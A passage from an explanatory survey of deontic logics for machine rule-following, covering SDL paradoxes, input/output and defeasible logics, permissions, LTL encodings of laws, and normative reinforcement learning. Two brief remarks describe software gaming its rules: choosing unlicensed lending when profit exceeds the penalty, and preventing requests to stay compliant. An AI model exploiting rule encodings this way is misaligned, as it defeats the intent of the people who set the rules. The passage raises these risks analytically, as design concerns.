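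These tests identify a controller's obligations but don't check whether it fulfils them. An obligation can disappear because the car acts badly. Suppose the car ought to change lanes at some point, but makes a poor choice first. If the best action is then to stay in its lane, it no longer has a duty to change lanes, even though it may still be able to. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that such an obligation carries over to the next moment if the car acts optimally and cannot fulfil it at once.

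### A constant for violations

A logic can also connect obligation to action without assigning values to histories. In the 1950s, Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently defined obligation in the ordinary logic of necessity. In Anderson's version, a constant V means "some norm has been violated", and Op is short for □(¬p → V), which means that necessarily, if p is false, some norm has been violated. The only special axiom is ◇¬V, which means that it is possible to violate no norm.

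Axiom D follows. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, there would be a violation whether p was true or false, so V would be necessary, contrary to the axiom that it is not. The other principles of SDL also follow, as does Op → ◇p, which means that whatever is obligatory is possible. Engineers can therefore reason about obligations with any prover for ordinary modal logic, but they also get all of SDL's problems, including the contradiction in Chisholm's example.

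The definition seems circular as an explanation of obligation, because V already refers to norms. Anderson originally read V as liability to a sanction, which avoids the circularity, but there may be duties whose violation nobody has a right to punish. This objection matters little to a programmer who only needs the formulas to have the right consequences.

John-Jules Meyer, one of the authors of the library specification described earlier, applied the same idea to actions in 1988. The result is called dynamic deontic logic. In it, [a]V means that V is true after every way of doing a:

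| Status of action a | Definition | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| forbidden | [a]V | doing a always leads to a violation |
| permitted | ¬[a]V | some way of doing a leads to no violation |
| obligatory | [not-a]V | not doing a always leads to a violation |

This suits machines whose programs consist of named commands. Like dated obligations, it also handles many duties that arise from a breach, such as apologising for a broken promise, because they begin only after the breach. Jones's phone call is harder to handle because he has to make it before he sets out, so a duty not to call that begins only after he has failed to go comes too late. Ross's paradox also arises: if mailing is obligatory, so is mailing or burning, because doing neither is one way of not mailing.

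Sequences of actions cause a further problem, because the definitions depend only on the final state. Suppose V is true just after a robot unlocks the drugs cabinet, but false again once the robot is back in its dock. The sequence "unlock the cabinet, then return to the dock" then counts as permitted. If V instead stays true forever after the first breach, every later action is forbidden because it leads to a state where V is true. Designers can avoid both results by using a separate constant for each rule and recording when each violation happens.

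### Miners in a flooded shaft

Dynamic deontic logic has named actions but no ranking of them, while the dominance rule ranks actions but ignores what the agent knows. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, presents Deontic Action Model Logic, which combines named actions with values and knowledge. Its main example is a well-known puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together, either in shaft A or in shaft B, and water is rising. There are enough sandbags to block one shaft, which sends all the water into the other. If nobody blocks either shaft, one miner dies. The table shows how many survive:

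| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The miners are already in one of the shafts, like the coin under the cup. If they are in A, the dominance rule requires the rescuer to block A, though the rescuer has no way of knowing this. In Cignarale's logic, each world has a number for how desirable it is, and the value of an action is the average over the worlds that the agent considers possible after it. The formula O(a|φ) is true if a has the highest value of the available actions and φ is true after it. So the rescuer ought to block neither shaft. (Despite the notation, φ is a result of the action, not a condition for it as in Åqvist's systems.)

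All worlds count as equally likely, and Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work. They would matter here because blocking A is the best action when the miners are more than 90% likely to be in A.

Comparing options by their average produces conflicting obligations when the best options tie. In the gambling example, gambling and refraining both have an average of 5, so the agent ought to gamble and also ought to refrain. The dominance rule gives the more natural answer that the agent has neither duty. Cignarale accepts conflicting obligations as a normal feature of deontic logic, but this conflict arises only because two options are equally good. Permission would describe the case better, but Cignarale leaves that to future work too.

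A second example has the same difficulty. Alice must choose a drug for a patient. Drug 1 almost always works, but never for people with a certain allergy, and drug 2 works 40% of the time for everyone. Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy, but Alice does not. On Alice's information, drug 1 has an average of 50 and drug 2 has 40, so she ought to give drug 1. If she knew of the allergy, she ought to give drug 2. Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to inform Alice, with the result that Alice knows and ought to give drug 2. But when Bethany decides, both drugs still count as open possibilities, so her average is 20 whether she speaks or not. By the same definition, she also ought to say nothing. The two obligations differ only in the added result that Alice then knows of the allergy.

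One of the published axioms also needs a correction. It makes O(a|¬φ) equivalent to "a is possible, and O(a|φ) is false". If φ is a contradiction, no action can make it true, so O(a|φ) is false. The axiom then makes O(a|¬φ) true of every possible action, including blocking shaft A. Adding "and a has the highest value" to the right-hand side removes the error.

### Rules or values?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas informally describe the dominance logic as "the logic of utility maximization", and the same description fits Deontic Action Model Logic. In both, the designer supplies numbers that determine the obligations.

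This has a practical advantage after a breach. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2020 paper, a car can stay behind a slower one or pull out into the opposite lane. Staying behind has a higher value, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, returning to its lane becomes the best action, so it ought to return within two time steps, and nobody has to write a separate rule for this case.

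But many of the derived obligations are things nobody would call rules. If every optimal action happens to keep the motor's energy use below some level, the car ought to keep it below that level. If the single best action is to let another driver merge as a courtesy, the car ought to do so, which leaves no room for doing more than duty requires. A developer who raises the weight on arriving early can also remove the obligation to yield without deciding to repeal it.

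The operators can still express rules if the values of histories are based on those rules. If every history without a violation has the value 1 and every other history has 0, an action that is certain to avoid a violation dominates one that might not, and how early the car arrives makes no difference. This brings Anderson's constant into stit logic. The dominance rule does not rank the actions when each carries some risk of a violation, even if one risk is 1% and another is 99%. Comparing average values using explicit probabilities would favour the action with the 1% risk.

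Many designers will still want a single set of weights that covers both the rules and the car's journey. They can write the rules separately as formulas and rerun the model checker each time the weights change. If the obligation to yield has disappeared, they will find out before the car is on the road.

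## How are exceptions, conflicts and permissions expressed?

A machine often has to follow rules that different people wrote independently, and such rules can conflict. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) mentions the case of SWIFT, the network for international money transfers. American anti-terror law required SWIFT to disclose certain information about its customers, and European law required it not to. SDL cannot represent this situation because Os and O¬s contradict each other under axiom D, where s is "SWIFT discloses the data".

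Dropping axiom D does not help, because O still combines the two duties into a contradictory one, which makes everything obligatory (deontic explosion), as in Chisholm's example. SWIFT would then have a duty to delete its records and another to publish them, although neither law mentions deleting or publishing them.

### Combining duties without an explosion

One could stop O from combining duties, so that Os and O¬s never yield O(s ∧ ¬s), but an example of Horty's shows that we need some combinations. Suppose Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and Smith ought not to fight in the army. It should follow that Smith ought to perform alternative service, but we can derive this only by combining the two duties.

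In 1973, van Fraassen considered a compromise in which two duties combine only if both can be fulfilled. Smith's duties then combine, but SWIFT's do not. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, show that the explosion can still be derived in another way. Let b be any unrelated sentence, such as "SWIFT deletes its records".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Os | premise |
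| 2 | O¬s | premise |
| 3 | O(s ∨ b) | line 1 and inheritance |
| 4 | O((s ∨ b) ∧ ¬s) | lines 2 and 3, since it is possible to fulfil both |
| 5 | Ob | line 4 and inheritance |

The restriction does not block line 4, because SWIFT can delete its records and disclose nothing. The mistake in line 4 is keeping "s or b" in force while ruling out s, when "s or b" was obligatory only because of s. The same mistake led to the conclusion that the student who couldn't get an A ought to get a C.

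Van der Torre and Tan's remedy is to combine obligations first and draw consequences afterwards. They use two obligation operators. The premises carry the first operator, which allows combination but not inheritance. Any result can then pass to the second operator, which allows inheritance but not combination. Smith's duties combine into "perform alternative service and don't fight", from which the duty to perform the service follows. In SWIFT's case, O(s ∨ b) appears only under the second operator, so it can't be combined with other obligations.

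Van Fraassen wondered whether a logic of ought-statements could do this alone or also needed a language for talking about the commands themselves. The two operators can do it, but only by separating the original commands from what follows from them. Norm-based logics do the same thing more directly by starting from a list of rules.

### Rules as pairs

In *Input/Output Logics* (2000), Makinson and van der Torre write a rule as an ordered pair (a, x), meaning that if a is the case, x should be. The pair is not a formula. It is neither true nor false, and nobody can negate it or put it inside a larger sentence, which respects the old point that norms have no truth value. Logic is only what they call, in *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007), the rules' "secretarial assistant". Given a list of rules G and some facts A, it does the following:

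1. Add to the facts everything that follows from them.
2. Find each pair whose first member is now among the facts, and collect its second member.
3. Add everything that follows from the collected sentences.

If Cn(A) is everything that follows from A, the output is Cn(G(Cn(A))), and Ox is true when x is in the output. Suppose a library has the rules (late, pay the fine) and (torn, report the damage), and a book is late and torn. Step 1 yields "late" and "torn" separately, step 2 collects both duties, and step 3 adds their consequences. These include "pay the fine or burn the book", so Ross's paradox remains.

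The facts do not automatically reappear in the output, so Åqvist's axiom O(A/A) has no counterpart here.

Makinson and van der Torre call this simplest version simple-minded output. Two further inferences, separately or together, give three stronger versions:

| Version | Added inference | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| basic | from (a, x) and (b, x) to (a ∨ b, x) | reason by cases |
| reusable | from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y) | treat a duty as if it had been fulfilled |
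| basic reusable | both | both |

Reasoning by cases matters when a machine lacks information. Suppose the rules require a robot to lock a door on weekdays and also at weekends, but its calendar is broken. Simple-minded output yields no obligation to lock the door, because the robot has neither "it is a weekday" nor "it is the weekend" as an input. Basic output does yield the obligation, because it allows reasoning by cases.

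Reuse is a form of deontic detachment, and whether it is safe depends on who has the duties. Pigozzi and van der Torre take two examples from Makinson. In the first, a publisher requires 12-point type if the text area is 25 by 15 cm, and 10-point references if the type is 12-point. An author with that text area ought to use both 12-point type and 10-point references. In the second, John ought to pay Peter $1000 if he owes it, and Peter ought to write a receipt if John pays. With reuse, Peter ought to write the receipt as soon as John owes the money, even if John has not paid. Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore let an agent build on its own duties but not assume that others will fulfil theirs.

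### What remains after a breach

None of these versions can handle a broken rule on its own. Makinson and van der Torre illustrate this with an example adapted from Prakken and Sergot. A cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. If the cottage does have a dog, the output includes both "no fence" and "fence". Because a contradiction implies everything, the output also includes every other statement.

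They set aside as few rules as necessary. They look for sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts but would become inconsistent with them if any other rule were added. The cottage example has only one such set. It contains the rule for when there is a dog, so the owner ought to have a fence and a sign.

The same method deals with conflicts, which usually produce several such sets. If the library desk has promised its only copy of a book to two readers for the same afternoon, one set contains the promise to the first reader and the other contains the promise to the second. A designer can count something as obligatory if at least one set requires it (a bold obligation) or only if all of them do (a sceptical obligation). The desk has a bold obligation to each reader. Its sceptical obligation is to lend the book to one reader or the other, which is a sensible instruction for a machine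 that can't lend it to both. SWIFT has a bold obligation to disclose the data and another to withhold it, but neither is a sceptical obligation.

If one rule has priority, the designer can keep only the preferred set. But somebody must supply the priorities, and there may be none. The standard example of a conflict without priorities is Sartre's student, who was torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the resistance against the German occupation.

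The results depend on how the rules are divided up. If we write the cottage's first rule as two rules, one against fences and one against dogs, the ban on fences still applies when there is a dog and conflicts with the duty to have a fence. There are now two sets, and the sceptical obligation is reduced to "if there is a fence, there must be a sign". Makinson and van der Torre leave open whether this is a virtue or a vice.

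Unlike Åqvist's systems, input/output logic distinguishes a single rule to deliver the medicine and log the attempt from two separate rules. For the hospital robot, this is at least partly an advantage, because a robot that can't deliver the medicine keeps the duty to log the attempt only if that duty is a separate rule.

The method also assumes that the facts can no longer be changed. If the owner could still give the dog away, "no dog" would be the most useful instruction on the list, but the method removes it. A planner should therefore enter something as a fact only if it can no longer change it.

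### Rules that can lose

Defeasible deontic logic has priorities and exceptions built in. Its rules normally establish their conclusions, but other rules can defeat them. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, describe a version with these components:

- A strict rule has no exceptions, such as "every ambulance is a vehicle". (The 2012 version leaves strict rules out for simplicity.)
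- A defeasible rule creates an obligation or a permission unless something defeats it. Order ⇒O Pay means that whoever places an order must normally pay, and ⇒P does the same for permissions.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but never establish one. For example, a defeater can free premium customers from paying for special orders within seven days without giving them any other deadline.
- A superiority relation, written r2 > r1, records which of two rules wins if they clash.
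- A chain, written a ⊗ b, means that a is obligatory, and that b becomes obligatory if a is not fulfilled.

To derive Oq (q is obligatory), we need a rule for q whose conditions are met. Every rule for the opposite must either fail to apply or be overridden by a stronger rule for q. If two opposing rules apply and neither is stronger, we can derive neither conclusion. This prevents the conflict from making every formula derivable.

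An exception usually has to be written as a permission or a defeater, not an obligation. Suppose U-turns at traffic lights are forbidden unless a sign permits them. If a programmer writes the exception as an obligation and ranks it above the ban, every driver who sees the sign is obliged to make a U-turn.

All conclusions concern single sentences such as "pay" or "don't pay". The language has no formulas like O(m ∨ b) or O(w ∧ a), so Ross's paradox and the pragmatic oddity do not arise. But there is no inheritance either, so a ban on entering a cycle lane does not cover entering one slowly unless the programmer links the two.

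### A ban, a licence and a penalty

Governatori and colleagues take an example from Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009. Section 29 forbids anyone to engage in a credit activity without a licence, on pain of 2,000 civil penalty units. (There is a criminal penalty too, of up to two years in prison.) They write this as:

- r1: ⇒O ¬CreditActivity ⊗ PenaltyUnits
- r2: CreditLicence ⇒P CreditActivity
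- r2 > r1

Suppose a firm lends money without a licence. Rule r1 applies because it has no conditions. The only opposing rule, r2, does not apply because the firm has no licence. The firm therefore ought not to lend. Since it does lend, the next obligation in the chain takes effect, and the firm ought to pay the penalty.

If the firm does have a licence, rule r2 applies and is stronger, so lending is permitted and the ban does not follow. The chain leads to the penalty only when the ban is in force and has been violated, so no penalty is due.

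| Facts | Ban on lending | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no licence, does not lend | in force, fulfilled | none |
| no licence, lends | in force, violated | due |
| licence, lends | overridden | none |
| no licence, no record of whether it lends | in force | due |

Parliament surely did not intend the result in the last row. Under the published definition, a duty counts as unfulfilled if its fulfilment is missing from the facts. That makes sense for payments, because a creditor can treat an unrecorded payment as unpaid. For a ban, it means that anyone with an empty file owes 2,000 penalty units. A programmer has to either enter "does not lend" as an explicit fact or change the definition.

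The second and third rows show the difference between a violated duty and an overridden one. Both firms lend, but the prover can still derive the ban only for the unlicensed firm. A monitor can then compare the ban with that firm's conduct and report a breach. The licensed firm commits no breach because the ban is overridden in its case.

However, overriding may remove too much. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is due to meet a friend for lunch has to rush a choking child to hospital. The duty to the child clearly overrides the duty to meet the friend. If the promise was the chain "meet for lunch ⊗ apologise", the duty to apologise is removed too, because it depended on the duty to meet for lunch. Most people would still apologise, so the apology needs its own rule, conditional on the missed lunch rather than on a breach.

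### Does paying the penalty count as compliance?

Governatori and colleagues use an invoice to argue for chains over separate rules. A customer must pay within seven days, or failing that with 5% interest, or failing that with 10% interest. The customer pays with 10% interest. If the contract consists of three rules, each applying when the one before is violated, the customer has broken two of them. If it is the single chain "pay in seven days ⊗ pay 5% ⊗ pay 10%", the customer has complied, though to a lower degree than by paying within seven days. Governatori and colleagues think the law would also treat the customer as having complied.

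That seems right for the invoice, where the supplier has in effect offered three prices. It is much less plausible for section 29. Paying the penalty doesn't give a lender a licence, and nobody would call the lender compliant, even to a low degree. Yet the two cases have the same form. If a company's software searches for any compliant plan and counts a completed chain as one, it can choose unlicensed lending whenever the profit exceeds the penalty. The prover derives the ban as well as the penalty, so the information needed to prevent this is still available. The designer has to record which chains list prices and which impose punishments, because ⊗ doesn't distinguish them.

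### Two kinds of permission

In SDL, an act is permitted if it is not forbidden, which logicians call weak permission. Strong permission requires a rule that grants it, such as r2 in the credit example. SDL cannot express this distinction. It also cannot represent gaps, where no rule forbids or permits an act, because "p is forbidden or p is permitted" is one of its theorems. Von Wright, who had started from permission in 1951, later came to think that a body of rules can have such gaps.

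Eugenio Bulygin, cited by Pigozzi and van der Torre, argues that strong permission has an effect even where there was no ban to begin with, because once a higher authority permits something, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it. For example, if hospital management permits robots to use the main lift, a ward manager's later ban has no effect. If management had never mentioned the lift, the ban would stand.

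Explicit permissions also have consequences, and Makinson and van der Torre distinguish two ways to work them out. Forward permission is used to determine whether a user may do something now. We treat one explicit permission as if it were an obligation, add it to the real obligations, and see what follows from the rules. Only one permission is added at a time, so a patient who may take one painkiller and may take another does not automatically have permission to take both.

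Backward permission limits what a rule-maker may forbid with a new rule. Suppose the only permission is that adults may vote. The unemployed have no forward permission to vote, because an unemployed person might be a child. But they have backward permission, because a new rule banning the unemployed from voting would forbid some adults to vote. Anyone who updates a machine's rules could check whether each proposed ban conflicts with an existing permission in this way.

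Weak permission is easy to compute but can mislead. If the only rule is that employed people must pay tax, and nothing is yet known about Anna, simple-minded output contains no duties, so "Anna has a job and pays no tax" is weakly permitted. A planning program that checked this outcome would find it allowed, and the duty would appear in the output only after Anna had taken the job. The program should add the job to the facts before checking whether she may leave the tax unpaid.

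### Are you free to choose when two duties clash?

If neither of two opposing duties prevails, neither act is forbidden, so it seems that both are weakly permitted. The rescue ship Sea-Watch 3 was subject to opposing duties in 2019. Maritime law requires a ship to assist a nearby vessel in distress, but an Italian government decree banned the Sea-Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in the Italian Contiguous Zone. *Deontic Argumentation* (Governatori and Rotolo, November 2025) adds a rule that a ship permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear.

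Suppose that the ship alerts the authorities but stays, and that nobody has decided which law prevails. If the conflict creates a weak permission not to assist, the ship ought to have kept clear and has broken the rules. If it creates no permission, the duty to keep clear never arose. (An Italian tribunal later held that maritime law prevailed in this case.)

In formal argumentation, arguments attack one another and a definition determines which ones survive. Whether two conflicting duties leave weak permissions depends on that definition. Governatori and Rotolo prove that two standard definitions, grounded and stable semantics, never support a weak permission in this case. The arguments for the two duties attack each other and neither is defeated, so the argument for a permission not to assist still faces an attack from the duty to assist. Their own definition rejects an argument for a duty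 as soon as an applicable rule opposes it, so both duties fail and both permissions follow.

Their definition matches the usual meaning of weak permission, but it means that two contradictory instructions leave a robot as free as no instructions would. The designer may prefer the robot to stop and ask when a conflict is unresolved, which requires the program to record that the duties conflicted.

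### Tea or coffee

A host who tells a guest "you may have tea or coffee" normally lets the guest choose. Adding the principle that P(p ∨ q) implies both Pp and Pq to standard deontic logic would capture this, but it would also make any one permission imply every other. Let t be "the guest has tea" and b be "the guest burns down the kitchen". Standard deontic logic derives P(t ∨ b) from Pt, and the added principle then derives Pb.

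| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pt | premise |
| 2 | P(t ∨ b) | line 1; a ban on "t or b" would include a ban on t |
| 3 | Pb | line 2 and the new principle |

Under the free choice principle, permission to do A or B implies permission to do each. In standard deontic logic (SDL), permission to do A already implies permission to do A or B, so adding the principle would mean that anyone who may have tea may do anything. The principle also makes SDL contradictory. SDL permits every tautology, so by the same steps it would permit the impossible, which its necessitation rule forbids.

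Line 2 relies on inheritance, but giving up inheritance is not enough. "The guest has tea" is equivalent to "the guest has tea and burns down the kitchen, or has tea and doesn't burn it down". If we can exchange equivalent sentences, the new principle lets us derive permission to have tea while burning down the kitchen directly from Pt.

A leading repair leaves P as it is and treats free choice as something the listener infers from the conversation. A host who knew there was only tea would have said so, and the guest infers from the wider offer that both drinks are available. There is good evidence for this. "You may not have tea or coffee" normally means both are forbidden, which is what ¬P(t ∨ c) means in SDL. If free choice were part of the meaning of P, the sentence would deny only that the guest has a choice between them. The inference also disappears if the host adds "but I forget which".

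A programmer should translate the offer as two permissions, Pt and Pc. These don't permit both drinks together, and nothing follows from them about the kitchen. The programmer can't translate every "or" this way, because the same sentence means P(t ∨ c) when the speaker is unsure which drink is permitted.

Governatori and colleagues use a special symbol to chain permissions in order of preference, and they apply it to American copyright law. The statute lets a copyright owner recover actual damages or choose statutory damages instead. In their chain, however, permission for statutory damages follows only if the prover has refuted permission for actual damages, which makes statutory damages a fallback rather than an option the owner can choose freely. Two separate permission rules would fit the statute better.

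### When no rule mentions the action

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes a run-time check of a machine's proposed actions against explicit rules. The checking component has to return a verdict on every proposal, including those the rule writers never thought of. For example, a delivery robot's planner might propose pushing aside an empty wheelchair that blocks a corridor, when no rule mentions wheelchairs.

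| Default | Verdict on the wheelchair | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| weak permission is enough | push it | the authors forgot a ban |
| strong permission is necessary | leave it | the authors forgot a permission |
| a gap is a separate result | ask somebody | nobody answers in time |

SDL imposes the first default. A designer who wants either of the others needs a logic with strong permission.

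If the robot needs strong permission, meaning a rule that explicitly permits the action, and no rule mentions pushing the wheelchair or waiting in the corridor, it may do neither. The designer must therefore name a fallback that is always permitted. A fallback that suits a hospital robot, such as standing still, may not suit a car on a level crossing.

A rule set can also mix the two defaults. Section 29, for example, forbids a class of activity and then permits it for licence holders, but does not restrict other trades. A hospital could likewise forbid its robot to touch anything in the pharmacy without explicit permission, but in the corridors let it do anything that is not forbidden.

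In defeasible deontic logic, the priorities between a general ban of this kind and the duties that conflict with it need to be set carefully. Suppose the robot has a duty to fetch insulin from the pharmacy in an emergency, and nobody has ranked this duty above the ban. Then neither the ban nor the duty follows from the rules. Fetching the insulin is weakly permitted, because no prohibition follows, but the robot is not obliged to fetch it.

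## Can temporal logic state the rules without an obligation operator?

Engineers who verify hardware and software usually write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL) rather than in any of the logics described so far. LTL has operators for time but none for obligation. A model checker then tests the requirements against every possible run of the system, a technique that works on an industrial scale. If LTL can also express rules that a machine might break, engineers can check those rules with tools they already have.

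### Always, eventually, until

An LTL formula is true or false of a run, which is an endless sequence of states. The language adds four operators to propositional logic:

| Operator | True at a given moment of a run if |
| --- | --- |
| next p | p is true at the following moment |
| always p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| eventually p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| p until q | q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before then |

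(The usual abbreviation for "eventually" is F, which has nothing to do with the F for "forbidden".)

Two rules for the hospital robot might be:

- always (unlocked → nurse): whenever the drugs cabinet is unlocked, a nurse is present.
- always (request → eventually delivered): a delivery follows every request for medicine.

The first is a maintenance obligation, whose content must be true at every moment while the obligation is in force. The robot violates it as soon as the cabinet is unlocked with no nurse there. The second is an achievement obligation, whose content must become true at least once while the obligation is in force. The robot violates this kind of obligation only when the time for fulfilling it runs out. But "eventually" sets no time limit, so late medicine could always still arrive, and a monitor can never report a breach.

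A deadline solves this. Let "deadline" be true ten minutes after the request. The rule becomes always (request → (¬deadline until delivered)), and the robot violates it if the ten minutes pass without a delivery. Nothing the robot does afterwards can make the formula true for that request, so a separate formula must require the robot to deliver late rather than not at all.

*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) points out another weakness of rules with deadlines: an act from before the rule came into force can satisfy them. Suppose a library's program stores "this borrower has paid a fine" as a permanent fact. When the same borrower returns a second book late, "eventually paid" is already true, so the program never requires the second fine. It should record each payment as an event linked to a particular book.

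### An excuse that works too well

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, accepts that LTL describes sequences of events well but doubts that it can represent legal rules. The argument uses a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
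3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A firm with no court order collects personal information and medical information at the same time. It then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread, which excuses the breach of section 1. But the firm never had permission to collect personal information, so it had no permission to collect medical information either and has violated section 3. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

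To translate the act, Governatori treats a prohibition as a maintenance obligation, so "p is forbidden" becomes "always ¬p". In SDL, permission is the absence of a prohibition, and "not always ¬p" is equivalent to "eventually p", so "p is permitted" becomes "eventually p". Translating Section 2 requires another operator, ⊗, similar to the one for chains in defeasible deontic logic. The formula a ⊗ b is true if a is always true, or if a is false at some moment and b is true then or later.

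Let c stand for "a court order authorises the collection", i for "the firm collects personal information", m for "the firm collects medical information" and d for "the firm destroys the personal information unread".

| Intended meaning | Formula | Why it is true of the firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, and destroying it makes amends | ¬c → (¬i ⊗ d) | the firm collects it, then destroys it |
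| a court order permits collecting personal information | c → eventually i | there is no court order |
| if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | always ¬i → always ¬m | the firm does collect personal information, so the "if" part is false |
| if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | eventually i → eventually m | the firm collects both |

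All four formulas are true, so a model checker would pass the firm as compliant. The third formula should have been false. Its condition was meant to be "if the firm *may* not collect personal information", but it was written as "if the firm never *does* collect it". The firm does collect it, in breach of section 1, so the condition is false and section 3 no longer applies to the firm.

The second formula also has the opposite problem. It is false when a firm obtains a court order and decides not to use it, although the firm has done nothing illegal.

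Governatori concludes that this translation fails, but not that every LTL translation must fail. A similar paradox arises in SDL, which has an obligation operator. If the states where a firm has made amends count as acceptable, and an act is permitted when it happens in at least one acceptable state, then the illegal collection counts as permitted. Governatori conjectures that every logic that defines permission this way has the same problem.

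### Describing the runs instead

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation. That a firm may collect information and that it will collect it are quite different claims, so it is no surprise that using one for the other gives absurd results. Instead of translating each rule, they write one formula for each legal verdict:

| Verdict | Formula |
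| --- | --- |
| fully compliant | always (c ∨ (¬i ∧ ¬m)) |
| weakly compliant | eventually (¬c ∧ i), and always ((¬c ∧ i) → eventually d), and always (¬c → ¬m) |
| violating | eventually (¬c ∧ (m ∨ (i ∧ ¬eventually d))) |

Every run fits exactly one of these. The firm in the example collects medical information without a court order, so its run is correctly classified as violating.

Engineers can treat duties that arise after a breach the same way by adding a label for the breach. Let v be true whenever the firm collects personal information without a court order. The duty to make amends is then the ordinary LTL formula always (v → eventually d). The label works like Anderson's violation constant, except that it marks the breach of one particular rule. Chisholm's contradiction does not arise, because there is no obligation operator O whose contents the logic could combine.

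The formulas still need some repairs. A firm that has not destroyed the data can always claim that it will do so later. Because d does not identify whose data the firm destroys, destroying one person's file makes amends for every earlier collection. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that a real law would set a time limit, and they suggest replacing d with "¬read until destroyed". LTL can express all of these repairs if each file has its own letter.

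### What the formulas leave out

The rule on medical information in section 3 depends on a permission that appears in none of the three formulas. Alechina and colleagues worked out themselves that only a court order grants this permission, and wrote c in its place. If parliament decided that a person's consent also permits collecting personal information, a programmer using defeasible deontic logic would add one rule, and the permission to collect medical information would follow. A programmer using LTL would have to work out the consequences and rewrite all three formulas.

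Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply, objecting that humans must first do the legal reasoning and that the check is then uninformative. He is right that humans must do the reasoning, but the check is uninformative only if someone derives the formulas from the system under test, which is then bound to pass. Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the act, so a model checker can use them to find violations by any firm.

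Conflicting duties cause a different problem. SWIFT's two duties become always (request → disclose) and always (request → ¬disclose). No run with a request satisfies both formulas, so the model checker rejects every such run, whether or not SWIFT discloses the data. A program that searched for a fully compliant plan would try to prevent requests from arriving. An engineer can keep the formulas separate and record which one each run violates, but choosing between them requires a priority from outside LTL.

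LTL also has no way to mark a formula as a rule. "Always, salaries do not fall" has the same form as "always, ages do not fall", although an employer can break only the first. The engineer has to make the distinction outside the formula, by listing it as either an assumption about the system or a requirement. The model checker ignores every run in which a salary falls if the salary formula is an assumption, and searches for those runs if it is a requirement.

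### One formula for two duties

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni proved in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no LTL formula can represent an obligation in the way that O(p/q) does. Suppose such a formula existed and was true of exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Its negation would then mean that p is not obligatory given q, which is a permission. Since no run can violate a permission, the negation would have to be true of every run. The formula and its negation would therefore both be true of the runs that comply with the obligation, which is a contradiction.

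The proof assumes that complying with a norm is the same as making a formula true, and the contradiction shows that it is not. A formula that becomes false when a borrower returns a book late cannot state that the library requires its books back, because that is still true.

LTL can provide a formula that describes compliant behaviour, such as always (q → p). Neufeld and colleagues generate these formulas automatically. Their program goes through every combination of the labels that describe a state, such as "at a tree" or "carrying wood". For each combination, a prover for defeasible deontic logic works out what is obligatory. If the combination violates an obligation, the program adds it to a list of bad states, and the final formula requires the agent never to enter one. With 20 labels, the program must call the prover more than a million times, but it does this only once, before training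 begins.

This means nobody has to translate the exceptions by hand, which *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) warns is a source of human error. But the reasoning about exceptions and priorities still happens in the deontic logic, and LTL only stores the results.

They tested the method on a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and takes them to market. One rule forbids deforestation but permits the merchant to pick up wood if it is not carrying any. The generated formula correctly limits the merchant to one piece. A stricter version also restricts cutting down trees. Labels describe states, not actions, so the program has to express "cuts down a tree" as "at a tree now, at wood next". If there were loose wood beside a tree, a merchant already carrying wood could not walk from the tree to the loose wood, because the formula would treat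 that step as cutting down the tree.

Duties after a breach are harder to handle. The merchant must stay out of areas with bandits, but if it enters one, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a single formula cannot preserve both duties in cases like this:

| Target | What happens to the rules | What the merchant does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| full compliance | the duty to negotiate becomes redundant, because the merchant never meets bandits | cannot leave home, since every route passes through a dangerous area |
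| weak compliance | the duty to avoid danger becomes redundant, because negotiating makes amends | walks through both dangerous areas, though it could avoid one |

They selected these routes by hand because the tool for enforcing the formulas during training was still under development. For Forrester's gentle murderer, the instruction to kill gently is pointless under full compliance, and weak compliance allows any gentle murder. A different system, which runs a deontic prover before every move, produced the intended behaviour in the game.

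The three formulas for the privacy act avoid this problem because they distinguish full from weak compliance, so a program could aim for full compliance and fall back on weak compliance. But the training methods considered here accept only one target. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan later switched to penalties for violations.

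### Putting the operator back

Another option is to add the obligation operator O to LTL. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) does this by combining LTL with SDL. Each moment has its own accessibility relation, so the set of acceptable worlds can change over time.

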